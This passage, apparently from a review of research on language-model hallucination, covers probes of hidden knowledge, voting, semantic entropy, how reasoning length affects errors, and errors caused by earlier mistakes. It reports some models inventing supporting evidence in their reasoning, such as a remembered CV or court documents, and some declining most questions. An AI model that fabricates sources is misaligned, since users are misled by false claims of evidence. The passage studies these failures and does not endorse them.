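Some of the perfect selector's 44.3% comes from luck rather than unused knowledge. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws. A model that guesses among plausible names will sometimes pick the right one, and Gekhman and colleagues also suggest guessing as an explanation. A selector without access to the facts could not tell a correct guess from the others.

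### Right answers that never came up

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 draws were wrong, so no selector could have picked a right answer. A right answer with a 0.3% probability on each draw would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so most of the missing answers were probably less likely than that.

To find out whether the models nevertheless held some of these facts, the team added the reference answer to the list of candidates wherever it was missing. They then scored every candidate and calculated, for each question,

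K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K is 1 if every right answer scores above every wrong one. K depends on how the candidates are scored, and the team compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the probabilities of the model's output tokens. The internal score comes from the probe, which estimates how likely an answer is to be right from the numbers the model computes while processing the question and the answer.

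The probe needs training, which could introduce outside knowledge. The team therefore trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test. They used only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one drawn at T = 2. They wanted the probe to learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, rather than questions the model can answer from those it can't.

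One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It gave "Volvo" 0.012 and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", almost zero. "Volvo Buses" did not appear in any of the 1,000 draws. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all four wrong candidates. K was 3/8 when the team scored the answers by their probability and 8/8 when it used the probe.

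The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations of three models and four question types. Its advantage over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues call this gap hidden knowledge.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where no wording of the right answer came up and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. If the missing reference answers had been added to the samples, choosing by the probe would have raised average accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%.

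The 7.2% are only about one in eight of the questions on which every draw was wrong. On the rest, the probe did not rank the right answer first even when the team supplied it, so missing knowledge remains the simplest explanation for most of these errors.

### Does ranking an answer first amount to knowing it?

People often recognise a name on a list that they could not have recalled, and we usually say that they knew it in some sense. Gekhman and colleagues likewise compare the model's case to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They argue that ranking answers is better evidence of knowledge than judging them one at a time. A model can mark an answer as wrong because it is unsure, without knowing the right one. To get a K of 1, the right answer has to rank above every wrong answer to that question.

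Luck also probably doesn't explain most of the cases. By the paper's counts, the questions about spouses averaged more than 200 distinct answers each, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

I think the results establish something weaker than knowledge in the everyday sense, for three reasons. First, the top-ranked answer can still have a low score. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1, which, if read as a probability, would mean the answer was more likely wrong than right.

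The probe may also respond to features other than truth. Its examples of right answers were greedy outputs that matched the reference exactly, while its examples of wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odder text. It could have learned partly to score clean, standard names higher, and the added reference answers are names of that kind. Using correct answers from other questions as decoys would test this. If the probe often ranked those decoys first too, the 9% would overstate the models' knowledge.

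The definition also leaves out related facts, as the team acknowledges. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France, for example, should also know that it is a city in France. Although the definition covers every phrasing of a question, the experiment used only one phrasing of each.

Someone who wants fewer errors faces the same practical problem whichever word is right. The information that ranks "Volvo Buses" first has almost no influence on what the model writes, and drawing more samples doesn't change that.

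Asking the model is a simpler way to use some of this information. The team showed each model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of a yes. In every combination, this probability ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did. Zhang and colleagues had relied on the same difference between judging and generating when they asked models about their own false claims in a new session. But asking the model is not reliable either. Gemma gave the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", and the wrong answer, "BMW Group", the same score of 0.98.

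### Fifteen answers and a vote

The models in that experiment had at most 9 billion weights and answered without reasoning first. Zhao and colleagues, who mainly studied longer reasoning, also tested voting on five reasoning models. They sampled up to 15 answers to each question in SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, a set of questions that reflect what people commonly want to know.

Accuracy barely rose for most models. With 15 samples per question, o3-mini generated 15 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy stayed the same. GPT-5-mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained about one point on SimpleQA with the first five samples and nothing after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, 4 points on SimpleQA.

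But the hallucination rate fell for every model between 1 and 15 draws, by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5-mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. To see what replaced the errors, the team took the questions that a model got wrong with one draw but not with the vote, and counted how many of the votes were abstentions.

| Model | SimpleQA, now an abstention | FACTS Parametric, now an abstention |
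|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.9% | 85.5% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6% | 98.6% |

The remaining cases became right answers. Only Gemini, on FACTS Parametric, corrected more of its errors than it withdrew. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have broader knowledge, or that questions resembling web searches may suit a Google model.

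Voting can produce an abstention even when most samples are wrong. Suppose a model outputs "I don't know" with probability 30% and each of seven wrong names with probability 10%. A single sample is wrong 70% of the time, but with enough samples "I don't know" wins the vote, because the wrong answers are split among seven names.

The vote must also have turned some right answers into errors or abstentions. GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA fell by 8 points, and about a quarter of the avoided errors became right answers. That alone should have added at least 2 points to accuracy, but accuracy rose by only about 1 point.

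This is still an improvement by the standard set at the start, because the models made fewer false statements without a fall in accuracy. The vote mostly recovered the models' uncertainty, and it took 15 times as much computation as a single answer.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Instead of taking a vote, a developer can measure uncertainty by drawing several answers and treating disagreement among them as a sign that any one of them may be wrong. The program has to compare meanings rather than wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

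Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and others described in Nature in 2024, does this by sorting the answers into clusters with the same meaning. If p_k is the share of answers in cluster k, then

semantic entropy = −sum_k p_k × ln(p_k)

With ten sampled answers, semantic entropy is 0 if all ten mean the same, 0.33 if one differs from the other nine, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings and 2.30 if all ten differ. A program can withhold the answer, or send it to a person for review, when the entropy is above a threshold.

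Disagreement can also be harmless. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

The more serious weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer on every draw. Semantic entropy is then 0, just as it is when the model gives the right answer every time. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY measured how often this happens in seven sets of tasks, generally with ten draws at T = 1. Of the questions answered wrongly, the share whose draws all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

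The 99% probably overstates how often the models repeated an error, because the program put two answers into the same cluster if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were similar enough. Two long summaries that differ in a single figure can easily pass that test, even if only one is false. The 39% on AmbigQA is a better guide to real repetition, because the answers are shorter and the threshold was stricter.

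Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones poorly because so many wrong answers had an entropy of 0. The team scored it by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-5.4, the standard version of semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven sets.

A higher temperature should produce more disagreement among samples, and the team tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the share of questions with a single cluster fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. Even at the highest temperature, all the samples for about four in five questions had the same meaning, so voting could not change the answer.

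The extra variety at higher temperatures did not reliably expose errors either. The team also trained classifiers that combine the clusters with token probabilities. When the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.2, the classifiers' average score rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA but fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA. A high temperature can make a model vary its answer even when the original was right, which produces a false alarm.

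Token probabilities can reveal some errors that agreement between samples does not, because a model can repeat an answer while giving it only moderate probability. When all samples had the same meaning, the typical wrong answer had lower token probabilities than the typical right one on six of the seven sets. But depending on the set, 21 to 56% of these repeated errors had higher token probabilities than the median right answer, so neither agreement nor token probability helps detect them.

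### The same wrong answer every time

Using a larger model does not seem to fix this problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies what it calls self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer across random samples, and finds that they stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew. Four common types of error detector, including some that do not rely on agreement, did poorly on these errors. A cross-model probe improved detection, which makes sense if a second model does not share the first one's mistake.

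A repeated error might simply reflect a false belief, like GPT-4's claim that Willis Smith attended Dartmouth. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that a false belief could not explain. They worked in three steps:

1. Find trivia questions that a model answers correctly with greedy decoding and in five draws at T = 0.5.
2. Ask the same questions after an unusual introduction and keep those that the model now gets wrong. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student named Bob only needs to pass a test and should guess if he is unsure.
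3. Measure how certain the model is of the wrong answer, by the probability of its first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy.

For each measure of certainty, the team set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40% of the errors still fell on the certain side. Models further trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. Under the child's introduction, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the basic version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

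With Llama on one set of trivia questions, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. (The overlap is the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in at least one.) The confident errors were therefore not just noise in the measurements. Simhi and colleagues also tested three filters that withhold uncertain answers, and the one based on disagreement among sampled answers let the most errors through.

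The team deliberately provoked these errors, so their frequency is weak evidence of how common they are in ordinary use. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion weights, although the largest was at least as confident in its errors as a smaller model from the same family.

The experiment uses a stricter test of knowledge than Gekhman and colleagues did, because each model had produced the right answer several times. With the introduction in place, voting over more samples would only have confirmed many of the wrong answers, whereas removing the introduction would have restored the right ones.

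## Step-by-step reasoning on questions of fact: a test of 14 reasoning models

An odd introduction can make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. A model that reasons before it answers writes its own introduction, and its answer depends on what it writes. The prompt "Let's think step by step" removed most of GPT-4's errors on questions about primes, senators and flights, but many of those questions required reasoning. Kojima and colleagues found no such gain on questions that required recalling a fact.

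By mid-2025 several studies had found that reasoning models hallucinate at least as much as ordinary ones, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls the matter disputed. One team found that training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucinations, while another found that reinforcement learning often increases them even after such training.

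Zhao and colleagues test each model only against itself, so that differences in training don't affect the comparison. They ask whether some reasoning is better than none and, separately, whether more reasoning is better than a little.

### Models, questions and grading

The 14 models all date from 2025, and the experiments ran from June 2025 to March 2026. Developers offer different controls over reasoning, so the team lengthened the models' reasoning in three ways.

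| Control | Models | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effort level | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b | Low, medium, high |
| Effort level | Grok-3 mini | Low, high |
| Token budget | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 256 to 2,048 tokens |
| Token budget | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,024 to 4,096 tokens |
| Forced continuation | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and three small DeepSeek-R1 models | 0 to 12 extensions |

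Forced continuation works on open-weight models. Whenever the model tries to stop reasoning, a program adds the word "Wait" and lets it carry on.

The team used questions from three closed-book sets: 800 from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. One SimpleQA question is about who received a certain engineering award in 2010. FRAMES questions often require several facts. For example, a model has to identify the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

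The team prompted the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, so the team dropped it for those two. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, graded the responses, and its grades differed from those of human graders on 2 of the 300 responses that the team checked.

### Turning reasoning on

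Six of the models can also answer with little or no reasoning. The table shows their SimpleQA results without reasoning and then at the lowest reasoning setting tested.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 70% → 68% |
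| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 92% → 91% |

GPT-5 improved on every measure, giving twice as many right answers and about 40% fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 mini improved too, but its abstentions rose from 3% to 37% of the questions, which matched most of the drop in its wrong answers.

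For the other four models, the share of answers that were wrong hardly moved. What changed was how often they answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 42% of the questions without reasoning and 70% with it, and about two thirds of its answers were wrong either way. Qwen3-8B went in the other direction, from 81% to 33%, which removed 47 points of hallucinations without adding a single point of accuracy. (Claude's figures are less clean than the rest, because its prompt with reasoning also told it to use up all its thinking tokens.)

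Reasoning helped more on FRAMES, where facts have to be combined. Accuracy rose for all six models, and GPT-5's went from 14.6% to 64.9%. Without reasoning, GPT-5 had declined to answer three quarters of the questions. With reasoning it answered more of them, so its hallucination rate also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%, but the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 42% to 19%.

### Why reasoning helps with a fact that needs no working out

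It isn't obvious why GPT-5 does so much better on SimpleQA, where most questions ask for a single fact and leave nothing to derive. One explanation is that the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it directly.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words long, and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's gradable responses to either task were right. They counted it as recalled if the model also passed four questions asked without the passage. Two followed the order of the original text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

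GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% of these facts without reasoning and 11 to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, but only 5 to 20% of those that were not stored. It helped most with the facts that models recalled least well. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 percentage points for facts from rarely visited pages and by 11 for facts from popular ones.

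The gap between storing and recalling comes partly from the definitions, since a fact needs one success to count as stored and four to count as recalled. Wikipedia is also the text developers are most likely to have included in training. These two points don't explain the difference between stored and unstored facts as easily. That difference also fits what *Inside-Out* found in much smaller models, where missing knowledge seemed to cause most errors. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had failed to store 85% of the facts and the largest 23%.

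*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tests two explanations of how reasoning lets a model recall a fact it has stored. The experiments used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and most used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first is that extra tokens give the model extra computation, whatever the tokens mean. To test this, the team replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple templated questions. Ordinary reasoning gave 27.9% and 56.9%. On these figures, the filler produced roughly four fifths of the gain in single-answer accuracy that ordinary reasoning did.

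Some of that benefit may come from switching to reasoning mode itself, since developers may train a model more in that mode. But inserting "Let me think." only once did consistently worse than the long filler, so length matters too. On the SimpleQA questions, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then shrank steadily as the filler increased to 16,000.

The second explanation is that stating related facts helps a model recall the right one. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The team then extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest as a note with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

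The facts mattered most when the team drew up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. On this measure, reasoning let the models recall facts they otherwise couldn't, and the short list of facts gave most of the same benefit. The measure ignores wrong answers, so it can't show whether users would see fewer of them.

Recalled facts can also be false. The team had a model with web search check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA, the reasoning led to a right answer 41.4% of the time when all its facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

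Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the team also compared the two kinds of reasoning within each question. They plotted one success rate against the other and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some success rates are based on as few as ten answers, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis pulls a fitted slope below 1 even if false facts do no harm.

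Reasoning models may not yet use this ability well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked four of them trivia questions with and without an explicit request to think step by step. They conclude that the models do not do their best reasoning about remembered facts by default, although the request is unnecessary for mathematics or programming. The prompt can therefore still help a model that already reasons. Ma and Hewitt also found that further reinforcement learning can teach a model to recall facts better.

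### Lengthening the reasoning

A little reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy, but more reasoning mostly did not raise models' accuracy further. Zhao and colleagues found that o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points from nearly three times as much reasoning. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort.

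The two Gemini models were the main exception. Both gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and then stopped improving. At the smallest budgets, they often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. One FRAMES question asks who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning breaks off after giving her new birth year, 1958, and the model answers Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, the model works out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answers Harold Wilson. Of the FRAMES errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided with the larger budget, 71.5% became right answers.

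Meanwhile, the hallucination rate often rose. On SimpleQA, it increased between low and high effort by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5, this increase cancels the reduction from turning reasoning on, although accuracy remains about twice as high as without reasoning.

The hallucination rate fell for two models. Grok-3 mini's dropped by 2 to 8 points, depending on the question set. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's dropped by more than 12 points on SimpleQA as its reasoning tripled in length, though the model still hallucinated more than comparable open models.

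A single combined score can hide all this. SimpleQA's F-score averages a model's accuracy over all questions with its accuracy over the questions it attempts (using the harmonic mean). If c is accuracy and i is the hallucination rate, it works out as

F = 2c / (1 + c + i)

GPT-5 has an F-score of 53% at low effort, and Zhao and colleagues report that it stayed around 52% as the reasoning grew tenfold. With hallucinations up 9 points, a score of 52 to 53% implies an accuracy of about 44%, so longer reasoning added two or three right answers and nine wrong ones per 100 questions.

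The score barely changes because right guesses can offset many wrong ones. An extra answer raises F whenever its chance of being right is more than F/2. With F at 52%, a model can get almost three quarters of its extra answers wrong without lowering its score.

### Questions the model had declined

To find out where the new errors came from, the team looked at questions on which a model hallucinated after longer reasoning but not after shorter reasoning. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95.0% of these questions at low reasoning effort. The share was above 85% on the other two sets, and other models showed the same pattern.

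When longer reasoning removed an error on SimpleQA, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B usually declined to answer instead of getting the question right. They declined on 93.1% and 88.8% of these questions, respectively.

A new error can only come from a question that the model had declined or answered correctly, and a model with low accuracy has few correct answers to lose. A figure of 95% therefore does not show that declined questions are especially likely to go wrong. Some answers would also change if the same model ran twice at the same effort, but chance can't explain a net rise of 25 points on 800 questions. Because accuracy did not consistently improve, nearly all of that rise must come from a drop in abstentions.

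The prompt asked the model to answer only when it was sure. Longer reasoning evidently made gpt-oss-20b sure enough to answer more often, but it did not make the model right more often. When the team tested four models on SimpleQA without this instruction, all four started from much higher hallucination rates (above 90% for Qwen3-8B), and longer reasoning did not consistently lower them.

It remains unclear why some models become more willing to answer and others less. Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to decline when its reasoning is cut off early, so a larger budget lets it finish and answer more often, whether correctly or not. The effort settings of the OpenAI models impose no such cutoff in the published examples, so the change in those models must have another cause.

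### Signs of confirmation bias

Zhao and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes. Their main example is a SimpleQA question about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society.

At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considers 2011, 2012 and 2014, writes that it is uncertain and declines to answer. At high effort, it tries 2008, 2004 and 2005 and keeps returning to 2005. It first writes that he was "maybe" recognised that year. Later it writes that it remembers a list of fellows on the society's website and a line on his CV that both give 2005. It then writes that it is "fairly sure" and answers 2005, but the reference answer is 1993. Early on, the model had also written that the fellowships began in 2001, which would have ruled out the right answer.

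Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar with a question about a bail bond set in 2006. It declined to answer with 256 tokens, but with 512, the summary of its reasoning describes news reports and court documents that all give the amount as 2 million dollars. The bond was 3,000 dollars, and the model had no access to documents.

The team also measured where the wrong final answer first appears in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. On SimpleQA, the answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They conclude that when the model reasons for longer, wrong answers appear earlier and then recur more often.

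The first half of that conclusion holds only if position is measured as a share of the reasoning's length. The high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long as the low-effort reasoning. In a low-effort passage of 100 tokens, the wrong answer would first appear at about token 46. In a high-effort passage of 800 tokens, it would first appear 17.2% of the way through, at about token 138. At high effort, the model therefore takes longer to reach its wrong answer and then spends much longer on it. One would also expect more repetitions in a longer text. Counting how often right answers recur would show whether the model repeats wrong answers more often than right ones.

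Other work makes the idea plausible. Hu and colleagues describe a study which found that when reasoning models check their work, they mostly confirm what they already have and rarely change the final answer. But this would apply to right first guesses as well as wrong ones, and it does harm only when the first guess is wrong.

The reasoning text alone doesn't show whether the invented CV made the model confident. The model may have leaned towards 2005 for other reasons and produced the CV as a justification, much as GPT-4 produced factorisations for numbers it had already called composite. The filler experiment also showed that a model can change its answer after text that contains no reasons. Testing whether the CV had an effect would require changing the text and checking whether the answer changes too.

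### Right answers that thinking overturned

Longer reasoning can also cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, tested five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA questions, with thinking off and on, and counted the answers that changed. The first two columns below are shares of all the questions. The last is the share of right direct answers that were no longer right with thinking on.

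| Model | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right direct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 10% |

(The paper's introduction describes the 7.5% for the 8B model as a share of its right answers, but the table defines it as a share of all the questions.)

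Thinking raised every model's score by a net 4 to 7 points, but it also introduced many errors. In the 8B model, it made nearly two right answers wrong for every three wrong answers it corrected.

The reasoning behind the lost answers often contains phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". This looks like the opposite of the John Mylopoulos case, where the reasoning first expressed doubt about an answer and then settled on it. Both can happen when the model has stored a fact only weakly, because its first guess and anything it recalls to check that guess are then unreliable.

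Some of these losses may not be hallucinations caused by thinking. The grading has only two categories, so a switch from a right answer to "I don't know" would count as a loss. If the answers were sampled randomly, some would also change between two runs with thinking turned off in both. The 10 to 22% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the hallucinations caused by thinking.

Choosing between reasoning and a direct answer for each question would beat using either mode throughout, but a user who needs to ask the question doesn't know in advance which mode will answer it correctly. The paper's remedy is to train the model on both kinds of response to the same question, giving it less reward for reasoning that does worse than a direct answer.

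### Questions about things that do not exist

A question about something that doesn't exist is the extreme case, because there is no fact to recall. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) used a program to recombine parts of real names and terms into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only those that never appear in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens from web pages, books and articles. They then asked 21 models whether these things exist, what they mean, and when and where they originated. They counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

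The table gives the hallucination rates of four of the models on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms. The first two reason before they answer, and the last two are ordinary models.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
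| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b almost never said that an invented term exists when asked directly, but when asked where the thing originated, it named a place nearly three-quarters of the time. The second question assumes that the thing exists, and the model usually answered without correcting that assumption.

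Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. In their tests, the reasoning models did hallucinate more than most of the ordinary models, but Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, did worse than either reasoning model on every type of question. The models also differ in training and size, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

The comparison within gpt-oss-20b is more informative, and it associates more reasoning with fewer fabrications. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that the same model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose by 25 points as reasoning effort increased.

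Several differences could explain it. Zhao and colleagues compared low effort with high, while Jung and Gonen compared low with medium. The SimpleQA prompt also asked the model to decline unless it was sure, so it often declined at low effort, leaving many abstentions that longer reasoning could turn into errors. In PhantomBench the model answered more than half of the what, when and where questions at low effort, which left more room for that share to fall.

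Jung and Gonen also counted only the responses that reached a final answer. At medium and high effort, gpt-oss-20b often hit the length limit before answering. If this tended to happen on questions about facts the model had not learned, the count leaves out many of the cases most likely to end in a made-up answer.

A model can abstain and still say something false. The researchers checked the factual claims in 64 abstentions. In 11 of them, the model declined to describe the invented thing but then made a false statement about something related.

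## Errors already in the text: how a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones

Once a language model has written something false, it predicts the next token from text that includes the falsehood. Pretraining gives a model little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. At each position in a training document, the model predicts the next token from the document's actual preceding tokens, so a wrong prediction at one position doesn't affect the next. In use, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

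A simple calculation shows how errors could add up. If each step is right with probability p, all n steps are right with probability p^n. With a 1% error rate, 0.99^100 is about 0.37, so only 37% of 100-step texts are free of error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to get the number of steps H that a model completes without error with probability s:

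H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model's accuracy stays at 99% on every step, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693.

The calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same whatever has gone before, and that the model never repairs an error. (The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".) If errors make further errors more likely, the calculation underestimates the number of errors. For example, if the rate is 1% until the first mistake and 10% afterwards, the average number of errors in 100 steps rises from 1 to about 4.3. The share of texts with no errors is still 37%, because it depends only on the error rate before the first mistake. If models repair some of their mistakes, a text with an error in it can still end in the right answer.

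### Planting errors in a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs neither knowledge nor planning. The prompt assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result, without writing any reasoning.

Five of the seven models in the main test were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failed runs.

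The team also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text or the errors in it could explain this.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, accuracy was below its starting level, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They plot this decline and describe it as sharp, but don't give a single figure for it.

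Larger models removed the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Three models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the planted error rate rose. The team's explanation is that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern is in the prompt, whether it is a set of correct examples or a run of wrong answers.

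Trained reasoning did remove it. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason, since it rewards a model for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text plausibly. But the software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. The old mistakes may therefore have had no effect because the models did not use them, so this result does not show what happens when the mistake is in the reasoning a model is still writing.

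Prompting was less effective. Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps still did worse after a history with errors, although this test is less reliable because a program had to write the earlier reasoning. Asking the models to recheck the previous total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing because they often failed to recheck correctly, sometimes through arithmetic mistakes.

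A wrong number can also persist without any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, increase a counter by one at each of 400 steps. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps in total. But when Serval planted a wrong value in the history, the model kept counting from it in every run and never corrected it. Repeating the right value before each message brought the counter back to the correct count within one or two steps.

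These tasks are artificial. To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues read published records of failures by agents, models that carry out a task over many actions. They judged that roughly 20 to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, but they warn that whether an action was a mistake is often a matter of opinion.

### The same mistake in the model's words and in the user's

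A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because nothing prompts it to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued, or in the user's message.

In one example, a question about the sum of 1 and 1 is followed by the claim that the answer is 3. The model replied that the answer is 2 when the user had made the claim, but stopped without correcting it when the claim was in the model's own response.

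Tsui measures the gap as

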